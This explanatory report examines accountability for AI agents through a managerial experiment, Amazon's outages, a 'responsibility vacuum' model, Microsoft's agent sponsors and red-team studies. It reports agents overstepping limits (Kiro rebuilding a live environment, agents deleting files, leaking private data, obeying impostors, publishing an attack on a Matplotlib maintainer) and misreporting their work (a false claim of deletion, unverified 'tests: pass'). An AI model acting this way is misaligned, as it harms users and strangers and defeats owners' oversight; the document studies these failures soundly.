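Some summaries of the study apply a subgroup result to all managers. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, by BCG, the consulting firm whose researchers worked on the study, states that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the researchers framed AI as an employee, but does not mention that this result applies only to managers whose organisations list AI agents. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, likewise described the effect as if it held for everyone in the AI employee group. Among all managers in the March draft, the fall in errors found was about 1% and not statistically significant.

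The percentages also differ because they measure different things. In the March draft, the subgroup's F1 score fell by 16%, but its recall fell by 19%, from 37% to 30%. Recall measures the share of errors found, so "18% fewer errors" probably refers to recall. The researchers published a revised version in July 2026. HRD reports that error detection fell by about 16% in that version, while Heil reports 17%. Both say the effect appeared only in the subgroup, as does Krass's summary for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*

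### How far the subgroup result can be trusted

The subgroup was small, with about 187 members, or roughly 60 for each label, if it made up 23% of the 813 managers as in the survey. The difference between these managers and the others was statistically significant at the usual 5% level for F1 and for review requests, but only at the looser 10% level for responsibility. Heil adds that the researchers had not preregistered this split as their main one. When researchers emphasise a subgroup difference after finding no overall effect, that difference is more likely to be due to chance, so it needs a repeat test.

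The researchers also did not decide which organisations put AI agents on their charts. Those organisations tended to be larger, and their managers used AI more often. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, the technology industry and daily use of AI, and none produced the same pattern. Other differences between the organisations could still explain it.

The instructions for the two AI groups differed in more than the label. Managers in the AI tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool themselves. Managers in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier, reported to them and appeared on the department's chart. They could reasonably have inferred that software which had lasted six months was fairly reliable. Length of service is a less likely explanation because the human Alex had also joined six months earlier and appeared on the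 chart, but people may draw different conclusions from six months with software than from six months with a new colleague.

The experiment did not vary ownership, which is its main limitation for the question of named owners. The managers were the human reviewers under every label. The researchers did not name owners for some systems and not others, or tell some managers that a superior would question them about missed errors. Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing each agent with an accountable human owner, and Wiles told HRD that this person should be held responsible for what the agent does wrong. Their advice is reasonable given the results, but the experiment did not test it. The earlier flight experiments are closer to a test, and their results differed between students and pilots.

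People outside the organisation may also assign responsibility differently from its managers. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people assign more responsibility to a human who works with an AI, even when this is unwarranted, and warned that this could lead to scapegoating. If both findings hold, a manager could feel less responsible for an AI employee's work beforehand but get more of the blame afterwards. An organisation could reduce this mismatch by telling the manager in advance what they will have to explain, and to whom.

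### The six conditions

The experiments supplied most of the conditions that an accountable person needs, which is rare in a workplace.

| Condition | Flight task in Skitka's NASA report | Document review |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Accurate gauges and a map were always in view | Managers had the full drafts |
| Understanding | Students had instruction and two practice flights | Managers reviewed such documents at least quarterly |
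| Authority | Students could disregard the aid | Managers could flag errors or ask for another review |
| Technical means | Buttons for each response | Tools for highlighting and commenting, but no way to change ALEX-3 |
| Time | Ten seconds for each gauge event | 20 minutes for up to five documents |
| Motive | Course credit; the 2000 study added accountability | Tickets for judging correctly when to ask for help |

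A stronger motive could reduce errors because the other conditions were largely in place, but it may not do so for an owner who lacks those conditions.

Lack of time may have limited the document review more than any other condition. Managers had 20 minutes, which left four minutes per document if they attempted all five. Even with the AI tool label, they missed an average of 59% of the errors in the documents they reviewed, far more than the seven-point difference between the labels in the subgroup. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment did not measure how many of those errors managers would have caught with more time.

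## Amazon's senior approval for AI-assisted code changes

When AI tools let software engineers submit more code, the colleagues who review it can run short of time, as the managers who reviewed documents did. Many companies require a code review, in which a second engineer reads a proposed change before it reaches live systems. In March 2026, after a series of outages, Amazon reportedly began requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon denies introducing such a rule.

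### The outages and the part AI played

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent work without human intervention. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reported that the agent's output did not get the approval a human engineer's work usually would.

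Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of access permissions) and that any other tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. Both accounts can be true, since an agent can take a destructive step only if its permissions allow it. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region. Amazon denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

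*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, gave figures for two of them. On 2 March the site showed wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to that incident. On 5 March Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

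Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, probably the 2 March outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But an internal document for a meeting about the outages at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or protected tools that Amazon also sells.

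The reported causes call for different remedies.

| Outage | Reported cause | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | An agent rebuilt a live environment under misconfigured permissions | Narrower permissions, or a required approval before destructive steps |
| 2 March 2026 | An engineer followed AI advice based on an outdated wiki | A reviewer who knows the system well, or a corrected wiki |
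| 5 March 2026 | Someone deployed a change without formal approval | Software that blocks any deployment lacking approval |

A senior reviewer might have caught the bad advice, but could not have blocked a change that nobody submitted for approval. In December, a senior engineer could have stopped the agent only if it had needed permission before deleting anything.

### What Amazon changed

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Amazon required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

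Business Insider described a different arrangement, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems whose failure directly affects shoppers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives ordering and payments as examples. Under the reset, engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in a documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that applied Amazon's central reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction" and promised longer-lasting automated safeguards.

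If the reset applied to every change in those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI, Amazon could truthfully deny adding a requirement specifically for AI users, even though they now needed more approvals. That would make the denial consistent with Business Insider's account, but not with the senior sign-off that the Financial Times reported. AWS had separately made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after the December outage, with no reported requirement that the reviewers be senior.

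By June, Eric Brandwine, a senior Amazon security engineer, had told The Register that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) summarises the alternative he described. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs show that it acted for a particular engineer, who stays responsible for what it does. Its permissions are narrow, and automated guardrails apply whether or not anyone is watching.

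Brandwine also described agents that fixate on deleting and recreating a database when asked to upgrade it, much as Kiro reportedly did. He said that explaining in the agent's instructions why this would cause an outage worked better than just forbidding it. Hembree points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in this view, because customers can run far more of its agents if nobody has to approve each action.

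The 90-day reset that began in March would have ended in June, but public reports do not show whether it ended on schedule or whether outages became less frequent. Even if outages fell, it would be unclear how much extra approval had helped, because the reset also included documentation and automated checks.

### When changes outrun reviewers

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) models how required approval can stop working as a check. A company can run many agents in parallel, so the number of decisions that need approval in a given time can grow almost without limit. The number that people can properly check in that time grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers.

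While *G* is no greater than *H*, reviewers can read the code, run it and think about how it might fail. As *G* rises, they have less time for each change. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that there is a threshold, τ, which depends on the complexity of the changes, the reviewers' expertise and their tools. Once *G* exceeds τ*H*, reviewers no longer have the time they need to understand a change. They keep approving changes, but rely on substitutes such as passing automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review.

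They define the resulting responsibility vacuum formally. For a decision *D* and any person or other entity *E*,

ResponsibilityVacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E*: ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*)).

The decision took effect, but nobody had both the authority and the capacity to make it. Authority is the formal right to trigger the decision. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the change does and how it could plausibly fail, well enough to take responsibility for it.

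Under this definition, moving approval to more senior staff can create a vacuum. Suppose a junior engineer understands a change and has the right to deploy it. If the company transfers that right to a senior engineer who has no time to study the change, neither engineer has both the capacity to understand it and the authority to deploy it.

The model assumes that each decision needs a recorded human approval, that nobody is responsible for batches of decisions or for the system as a whole, and that the organisation favours speed over thorough checking. It covers only decisions that are irreversible or damaging if wrong, such as deploying code or making a payment.

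### Why more automated checks might not help

After a failure, companies often add automated tests. Software teams run these through continuous integration (CI), which checks every change before it is merged into the main code. CI can show that a program builds and passes the existing tests, but not that those tests are sufficient or that the change does what the company wanted.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding such checks widens the vacuum. Reading a passing result takes seconds and reading code takes much longer, so reviewers short of time shift their attention to the results. Eventually they stop routinely examining code and become less able to understand it, which lowers *H* even if the number of reviewers stays the same. This shift isn't visible in the approval log, which records careful and careless approvals identically.

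Romanchuk and Bondar give a schematic example of an even weaker check, a program that searches an agent's output for the words "tests: pass" and accepts them as proof without running any tests. After a failure, the reviewer can cite the automated checks, but those relied on the agent's own report, and no one both understood the change and authorised it.

They see three ways out:

- The organisation can limit the number of changes to what people can check, which gives up much of the speed that agents offer.
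- It can make someone answer for the results of a batch of changes or a whole system. That person accepts the risk that some individual changes will go wrong.
- It can let automated systems deploy changes on their own authority and treat the results as the organisation's liability. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that this formalises the vacuum for individual decisions.

Amazon's "controlled friction" may partly have been the first of these. If every change needs two reviewers and more paperwork, engineers will probably submit fewer changes. That could reduce outages even if the reviewers understood no more than before. Brandwine's approach is closer to the second, since an engineer answers for all of an agent's work without approving each step.

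### How well the model's assumptions hold

Romanchuk and Bondar present an argument without measurements. They say it needs no estimate of τ, because for any fixed *H* some rate of change must be too fast. That is simple arithmetic, but it leaves open whether Amazon or any other company has passed the threshold, and whether a sharp threshold exists.

Suppose reviewers have *T* minutes a day and a proper review takes *m* minutes, so that *H* = *T*/*m*. If they divide their time evenly, each of the *G* changes gets *T*/*G* minutes, which is less than *m* when *G* exceeds *H*. A review lasting half of *m* might still catch half of the faults, or almost none. Only the second would produce the abrupt change that Romanchuk and Bondar describe. It would take an experiment to find out which is true.

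Reviewers can also divide their time by risk, studying the most dangerous changes closely and letting the rest through with automated checks alone. There may still be no one who understands the changes they skip, but if they rank the risks well, those changes can do little damage. Ranking therefore makes the model matter less in practice without contradicting its definition.

The claim about automated checks concerns responsibility and doesn't imply that more checks mean more faults. A failing test can block a bad change at any hour, whether or not anyone understands why, and when it does, it is a technical limit like the £200 ceiling on the shop's refunds. A company could have fewer outages even as its responsibility vacuum widens.

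Better tools could strengthen such limits. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an AWS technique for finding and fixing rare bugs that combines AI with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to analyse a program. Tools like this could find faults that a hurried person would miss. Deciding what to check for would still be a problem, because a program can satisfy every property its developers specified and still do something the company never wanted.

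AI can also help a person review. A tool that shows which customers a change could affect, and what would happen if it failed, raises *H* because the reviewer understands more per minute. A tool that only reports "no problems found" encourages reviewers to stop there, because of automation bias. Romanchuk and Bondar would reply that even a good tool only moves the threshold, because *G* can keep growing. This is true of human understanding, but automated checking, unlike human checking, can grow with *G*.

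### An example with forty engineers

Requiring senior approval can reduce the time available to review each change. At a hypothetical company, 40 engineers use AI tools to submit 600 changes a day. Each engineer spends two hours a day reviewing colleagues' work, for a total of 80 hours, or eight minutes per change. If the company transfers approval to its five most senior engineers, who each have six hours a day for review, the total falls to 30 hours, or three minutes per change.

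Suppose a proper review takes 30 minutes and catches 60% of the faulty changes a senior engineer examines. Senior engineers can then properly review 60 changes a day, a tenth of what the company produces.

| Arrangement | Changes reviewed | Minutes each | Share of all faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues review everything | 600 | 8 | Depends on what a short review catches |
| Seniors review everything | 600 | 3 | Depends on what a very short review catches |
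| Seniors review 60 at random | 60 | 30 | 10% × 60% = 6% |
| Seniors review the 60 riskiest | 60 | 30 | 70% × 60% = 42% |

The last row assumes that the 60 riskiest changes include 70% of the faulty ones. If 30 of the day's 600 changes are faulty, 21 of them are among the 60 that the seniors read. The seniors catch about 13 of those, so about 17 of the 30 get through. If the 60 were chosen at random, the seniors would catch about two. Three-minute reviews of every change would be better than ranked review only if they caught more than 42% of faults.

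A ranking that places 21 of 30 faulty changes in the top tenth is a good one. If a ranking places only nine there, the seniors catch 18% of all faults. Both arrangements reported at Amazon amount to crude rankings. The sign-off rule would select changes by the author's rank and use of AI, whereas the reset selected them by the importance of the system. The second has the advantage of directing attention to where a fault would do the most damage, even if it does not predict which changes are faulty. Amazon could compare the two using its own incident records.

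Senior review also works better alongside colleagues' review than in place of it. If colleagues' eight-minute reviews catch 20% of faults, and the seniors' ranking works equally well on what remains, the two together catch about 54% and take 110 hours of reviewing a day. If the company instead required a senior engineer to properly review every change, it would have to cut its output from 600 changes a day to 60.

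Suppose an AI assistant halves the time a proper review takes. The seniors can then read 120 changes a day, which might include 85% of the faulty ones. If they still catch 60% of the faults they see, they catch 51% of all faults, up from 42%. But if they rely on the assistant and catch only 45% of the faults they see, they catch 38% of all faults, fewer than without it. The 60%, 70% and 85% are invented, but a company could estimate its own reviewers' detection rate with a seeded-fault test, in which it plants known errors and counts how many they find.

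### What is known about volume and attention

The accounts of Amazon's outages don't include figures for *G* or *H*, such as the number of AI-assisted changes a day or the minutes reviewers spend on each, but they give some reason to think the gap was growing. NDTV reported that engineers were shipping more code because of AI, and that this caused problems in the usual review process. TechRadar cited unnamed sources who said Amazon was aiming for 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week. Fortune (2026) reported that companies more widely were pushing engineers to produce more code with AI, often without proper oversight.

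Reviewers may also have had less time to focus. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, a company that monitors how employees use their computers. After the workers adopted AI tools, their time on email and messaging more than doubled and their uninterrupted work time fell by 9%. The analysis covered workers in general rather than code reviewers specifically, and it does not prove that AI caused the change. If the five senior reviewers in the example lost 9% of their reviewing time, they could properly review about 55 changes a day, down from 60.

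Amazon also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) objected that mandatory peer review requires the people Amazon had been laying off. The criticism is plausible, but the October cuts mostly affected middle managers, and Quinn does not show how many qualified reviewers left.

Code written and reviewed without AI also fails, so the number of AI-related outages means little without a comparison. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) notes that a large AWS outage in October 2025 came from a defect in conventional automation, with no AI-written code in the published cause. In November 2026, Microsoft's email service was down for most of a day. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the company traced the failure to a bug it had shipped in July, which locked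 up servers only under a certain kind of load. Microsoft said that AI agents were not involved. A senior engineer could easily read such a change carefully and still approve it. A useful comparison would count failures per change, with and without AI, in systems of similar importance.

### The six conditions

A senior engineer who must approve a colleague's change has clear authority to refuse it. Whether a refusal keeps the change out of the live system depends on whether the deployment software rejects unapproved changes. The 5 March outage suggests that engineers could sometimes bypass the approval process.

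Seniority adds less to a reviewer's information and understanding. A senior engineer has probably seen more systems fail, but a colleague on the same team may know the code better. Neither can tell from the code alone that an AI tool relied on an outdated wiki page. To catch that, the review would have to include the advice followed by the engineer who wrote the change, and where that advice came from.

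Time is the scarcest condition, unless the company also reduces the number of changes or frees senior engineers from other work.

Requiring senior approval could strengthen or weaken the motive to check code carefully. Engineers who expect a well-informed senior colleague to question them before a change goes live may prepare it more carefully, which fits the conditions Lerner and Tetlock found helpful. But with two required reviewers, each may assume the other has read the code, and the problem of many hands returns. A company that counts reviews also rewards quick approval. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, an October 2026 memo to Amazon's engineers, Terkowitz (2026) called counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed as measures and warned against turning them into targets. Terkowitz still expected these counts to track useful results for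 some time, so reviewers may continue to feel pressure to approve quickly.

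## AI agents with a named owner

An organisation that cannot have someone approve each of an agent's actions can still make someone accountable for the agent as a whole, as in the approach Amazon's Eric Brandwine described. Organisations that do this usually keep a register of their agents and give each agent an identity, meaning its own account, which carries its permissions and lets it sign in to other systems. They also usually name a responsible person in the account's record and set a rule for who takes over when that person changes jobs or leaves.

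An agent's permissions are technical limits, but naming an owner restricts nothing until that person uses some power over the agent. Products for managing agents combine the two, so an organisation can easily assume it controls its agents because each one has a named owner.

### Microsoft's sponsors and owners

Microsoft Entra is a system that companies use to manage their employees' accounts. An addition to it, Entra Agent ID, gives AI agents accounts of the same sort. Microsoft defines three roles for the people around an agent:

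- The sponsor answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether it should keep running and keep its access.
- The owner is a technical administrator who looks after its settings and credentials.
- The manager is the person the agent reports to in the company's hierarchy, much as on the organisation charts that Wiles and colleagues studied. Managers can request access for an agent's user account but cannot modify or delete the agent.

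The sponsor is therefore the closest role to a named owner. Microsoft's "owner" can even be another piece of software.

A sponsor is the only role that must be filled to create an agent identity, and the requirement is easy to meet. If a user creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, that user usually becomes the sponsor automatically, without having agreed to take responsibility for the agent. A group can also be a sponsor, which gives every member a sponsor's rights, and one agent can have up to 100 sponsors. A group protects the company against one person's absence but brings back the problem of many hands.

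Sponsors can disable an agent, delete it in a way that an owner can reverse, and change who its sponsors are, but they cannot change its settings. If the online shop used this system, the customer-service manager could stop the refund agent at once, but she would need a technical colleague to lower the £200 ceiling. She would also need help to restart the agent, because sponsors cannot re-enable an agent they have disabled, according to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), an AI-written summary of changes to Microsoft's documentation. That stops sponsors from restarting a dangerous agent alone, but it may also make them slower to switch off a useful one when they only suspect a problem.

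### What happens if the sponsor does nothing

Agents can receive access through access packages, which are bundles of permissions that an administrator defines. A package can have an end date. As the date approaches, Microsoft's system notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension if company policy allows it. The extension may need new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses that access.

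When an agent's access has an end date, the agent loses that access if its sponsor does nothing. Suppose the refund agent has 90 days of access to the payment system. If its sponsor ignores the notices, refunds stop on day 90, whereas with open-ended access they would continue until somebody intervened. But a useful agent may also stop because its sponsor is on holiday. After that happens once, the sponsor may start requesting extensions without checking what the agent does.

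The same question separates the parts of Microsoft's system that record a name from those that limit the agent.

| Part of the system | Result if the sponsor does nothing |
|---|---|
| Sponsor's name on the record | The agent carries on |
| Sponsor's power to disable the agent | The agent carries on |
| Transfer of sponsorship to a manager | The agent carries on with a new name on its record |
| Access with an end date | The agent loses that access on the date |
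| Inactivity policy, if an administrator enables it | An idle agent stops after 90 days, but a busy one carries on |
| Block on high-risk sign-ins, if an administrator enables it | An agent that the system rates as high-risk cannot sign in |

Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes the inactivity policy, then still in preview, which notifies owners after 60 days without activity and deletes the agent after 455 days. The policy would remove forgotten agents but would not affect the refund agent, which is active every day. Microsoft offers the block on high-risk sign-ins as a separate policy.

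Limits on an agent's account do not cover work it does with somebody else's access. According to Entra Diff, when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, Microsoft's sign-in rules treat the user as the one asking for access, so rules aimed at the agent's identity do not apply. Agents that run with their creators' permissions cause a related problem. A healthcare manager quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* said that a colleague with access to patient records could build an agent, share it, and in effect share the records too. Naming that colleague as the agent's sponsor would not stop other people from reaching the records through it.

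### When the sponsor leaves

When an agent's sponsor leaves, Microsoft's rule is that sponsorship passes to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft's overview describes this as automatic, but elsewhere the company lists the transfer among the tasks that administrators add to a workflow, along with emails to the manager and any other sponsors. The emails matter more than the transfer. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without such workflows, sponsorship passes silently, the agent keeps its permissions, and nobody actively knows they are now responsible for it.

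In that situation the register looks complete, since every agent's sponsor is a current employee. But the new sponsor has never heard of the agent, so they have no information about it and no motive to prepare to answer for it. The rule also moves responsibility up to managers. If eight employees each sponsor ten agents and two of them leave in a year, their manager gains 20 agents and probably knows less about them than the people who left did.

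End dates help here too, because the expiry notice goes to the current sponsor. A stricter rule would suspend an inherited agent's access until the new sponsor confirmed it was still needed. In 2026, Microsoft was previewing similar policies, under which sponsors must periodically reconfirm their agents and the system takes action if they do not.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published guidance on the same problem, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. According to the trade publication FutureCIO, the framework advises organisations to do four things. They should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before using it. They should make people "meaningfully accountable" by defining significant checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval. They should also apply technical controls, such as baseline tests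 and a list of permitted services, and tell users what they need to know to use the agent responsibly.

As part of identity management, organisations should tie each agent to a human user or department that authorises its actions, the law firm CMS explains in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. If the agent is tied to a department, as with Microsoft's sponsor groups, there may be no individual who expects to be questioned. Under the framework, organisations should also allocate responsibilities to outside parties, according to another law firm, Rajah & Tann Asia. This is useful because an agent's owner often cannot repair a fault in a model that another company trained.

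The framework calls for limits on what the agent can reach as well as a named owner. Its approval checkpoints are more fragile, because if there are too many, approvers will run out of time, as code reviewers do. Much therefore depends on what counts as "significant". It is not known whether organisations that follow the guidance have fewer failures. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the country's digital ministry (MDDI) calls the framework a living document and asks organisations to submit case studies.

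### What agents with owners did

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents with owners behave when other people can also talk to them. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used six agents and tried to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, files and a scheduler. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated virtual machine, a memory that lasted between conversations, and broad freedom to run commands, including ones that rewrote its own instructions.

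Each agent also had a designated owner, who had set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions. The study describes eleven cases in which something went wrong, including these:

- One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret for someone who was not its owner. The owner had to reinstall the program. The agent had reported the secret deleted, but the owner could still see the message in the mailbox.
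- Agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners if the requests did not look harmful. One handed over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the person asking.
- One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number and later disclosed it anyway, along with bank and medical details.
- Two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.
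- An agent accepted an impostor as its owner, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and reassigned administrative access.
- In a test after the two weeks, an agent that had again mistaken an impostor for its owner emailed its contacts a false accusation against an invented person.

The harm varied a good deal. The nine-day conversation cost little, because sixty thousand tokens is roughly the length of a short novel. Its duration is poor evidence of how quickly an ordinary owner would notice, since the researchers started it deliberately. The deleted files and disclosed bank details are more serious, because in an ordinary deployment an owner might learn of them too late to prevent the damage.

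The agents also refused to spread malicious instructions to other agents, forge the sender of an email, or alter stored email records. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked suspicious, and the second agent asked their owner how cautious to be.

An owner who stepped in could change an agent's decision. A researcher complained that an agent had published his name without consent, and pressed it until it agreed to leave the chat server. The agent repeated that commitment for over an hour. It agreed to stay as soon as its owner told it that the server was its own, but the owner first had to notice the argument and join it.

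### Why the agents did not act as if they answered to their owners

Shapira and colleagues conclude that people treat the owner as responsible, but that the agents do not "reliably behave as if they are accountable to that owner". The agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or forcefully.

Part of the explanation is technical. OpenClaw's instructions name the owner, but the model has no reliable way to check whether a message comes from that person. A language model receives its owner's orders, a stranger's requests and the contents of a document as one sequence of tokens. Shapira and colleagues argue that it therefore cannot reliably authenticate instructions. They suggest that giving the agent its owner's permanent account number, instead of just a display name, would partly help on a single platform but would be harder to apply across many.

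If they are right, software outside the model has to enforce the owner's authority. For example, a permission system could refuse to delete an agent's files until the owner confirmed the deletion from a verified account. If the agent mistook someone else for the owner, the system would still block the deletion. Naming an owner would matter in this case because the software would require that person's approval.

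The study shows that an agent can have a known, reachable owner with full power over it and still act against that owner's interests. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. They also did not compare these agents with agents that lacked owners, so the study cannot show how much the owners helped. The researchers were trying to cause trouble, the agents had far wider permissions than a careful company would give them, and later models may behave differently.

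Having a named owner also does not settle who should answer for the results. For the disabled email program, Shapira and colleagues list as possibly responsible the person who made the request, the owner who had not set up access controls, the developers of OpenClaw, the company that trained the model, and the agent itself. Under Thompson's test, the owner's share of responsibility depends partly on whether he should have known that such broad permissions were dangerous. An owner who chooses an agent's permissions is responsible for that choice even if he could not have foreseen the particular failure.

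### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Everyone involved in that study knew who the owners were. In February 2026, another agent running on OpenClaw harmed a stranger who could not find out who owned it. The agent had submitted code to Matplotlib, an open-source library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected the code, and the agent published an attack on him.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) analysed the incident in *No One to Blame*, using Shambaugh's published account, and described the attack as autonomous. The agent used a made-up human identity, and the person running it could not be identified. The agent was therefore the only identifiable party, and it could not be held accountable.

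Somebody presumably installed the agent, gave it access to the accounts it used, and could have switched it off. But no identified person has explained what the operator knew or what stopped the agent. If the operator told it to retaliate, this was harassment by a person using a tool. If the operator learned of the post only afterwards, the operator failed to supervise the agent. An operator who saw the post and left it up would be responsible for that decision. Each case calls for a different remedy, and calling the attack autonomous does not establish which one occurred.

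A company's register of agents could have helped only if a company was running this one. A person can run OpenClaw on a home computer without registering it anywhere. Shambaugh would have had someone to question only if the services where the agent submitted code or published its post knew who was behind it and were willing to pass on a complaint. Even then, a name would have helped mainly after publication. To prevent the post, the operator would have had to expect that complaint and require approval before the agent published anything. A service can also close an agent's account without knowing who runs it, which stops the agent there but leaves the operator free to start again elsewhere.

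Nguyen and colleagues used earlier research and 27 interviews with AI professionals to compile 20 questions that test for conditions under which nobody can be held accountable. They found 17 of the conditions in OpenClaw. They argue more broadly from such cases that no amount of effort can produce accountability while people, systems and institutions remain arranged this way, but accept that changing the arrangement may make it possible. One such change would be to require an identifiable operator for every agent that publishes or submits code, although an operator determined to hide could give a false name.

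### The case for a register

The best argument for recording an agent's owner is that otherwise nobody may be in a position to stop the agent, as the Matplotlib incident illustrates. A forgotten agent can keep its access to customer data or payments for as long as its credentials work. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* makes this case and describes the sponsor as the person who can immediately suspend an agent if someone may have taken control of it.

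A register also makes other controls possible. A company cannot review the permissions of agents it does not know about, or send an expiry notice when no owner is recorded. Almost all the governance practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* regarded an inventory of agents and their owners as the place to start. Its authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have an interest in that answer. Their survey of 370 executives found at least as much demand for limits on what agents can do. About 80% rated automated safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy as critical or highly critical.

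These figures measure what executives want, and nobody appears to have published an independent count of how many agents have an owner. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) assert that most organisations cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. They also report that machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1, but that figure includes automated workflows and other software accounts that are not AI agents.

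Even a reliable count of agents with a named person would be hard to interpret. Microsoft began automatically moving agents built in its Copilot Studio product to Entra Agent ID in September 2026. If the move gives each agent a sponsor by default, the share with a named person will rise without anyone supervising the agents more closely. More informative figures would include the share of sponsors who know they are sponsors and the time they take to disable an agent in an unannounced drill.

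A company could still have too many agents for its sponsors. Suppose 1,000 employees work alongside 80,000 machine identities, and one in 20 of those identities is an AI agent. If 100 managers share the 4,000 agents equally, each sponsors 40. Checking each agent for half an hour every quarter would take a manager 20 hours a quarter, which is feasible. But a fault starting at a random time would go an average of six and a half weeks before the next check. If one in a hundred of the shop's refunds were bad, the agent would issue about 130 bad refunds in that time.

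Microsoft expects customers to have thousands or even millions of agents and says that "manual oversight isn't possible" at that scale. Organisations can require sponsors or owners to confirm periodically that their agents are still needed and safe, but a Microsoft employee wrote in an online discussion that people still handled these reviews manually (Microsoft, 2026). The company planned to automate more of the process. Automation can send reminders about overdue reviews and remove access when nobody responds, but it cannot ensure that a sponsor understands what an agent does.

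### The six conditions

In Microsoft's system, an agent's sponsor has the authority and the technical means to stop the agent, but not to correct it. An administrator can also disable a blueprint, the template from which a company creates agents. This quickly shuts down every agent made from it, including those that work properly. If other organisations use the same blueprint, disabling it everywhere can make their agents fail too, which gives the administrator a reason to hesitate.

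Information about what an agent does is harder to get. Sponsors can look up an agent's access and activity, and they need these records because an agent's own reports can be false, as the owner of the disabled email program discovered. Sponsors also cannot count on the agent to ask for help. Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents took actions suited to a highly autonomous system but could not recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it to a person.

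Knowledge of an agent tends to be split between its sponsor, usually a product manager or team leader who knows what it is for, and its owner, usually a developer who knows how it works. The sponsor may approve access without understanding what the agent could do with it, while the developer who does understand has no say in the decision. This resembles the responsibility vacuum in code review, and the company can reduce it by having the sponsor and owner review the agent together.

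The time a sponsor needs to oversee her agents depends on how many she has and how fast they act. End dates reduce that time a little, since she has to act only if an agent should keep its access.

A sponsor's motive to check on an agent depends on whether anyone will question her. In Microsoft's system, the person who approves an extension of access comes closest to a forum in Bovens's sense, because the sponsor has to justify the request before the agent gets more time. If that approver knows the agent's work and sometimes refuses, the sponsor has a reason to find out what the agent has been doing.

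## Hospitals: who monitors clinical AI once it is in use

Microsoft's system records a responsible person for every new agent. In many hospitals, nobody is clearly responsible for monitoring an AI model after it is installed, so hospitals show what can go wrong without an owner. Most of the models discussed here predict something about a patient, such as the risk of a serious infection, and a nurse or doctor then decides what to do.

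### Why a clinical model needs watching

A clinical model learns from the records of past patients at particular hospitals. Its predictions can become less accurate when patients, treatments or equipment change, even if the only change is a new scanner or treatment guideline. This problem is known as data drift. A model can also perform badly from its first day if a hospital's patients differ from those it learned from.

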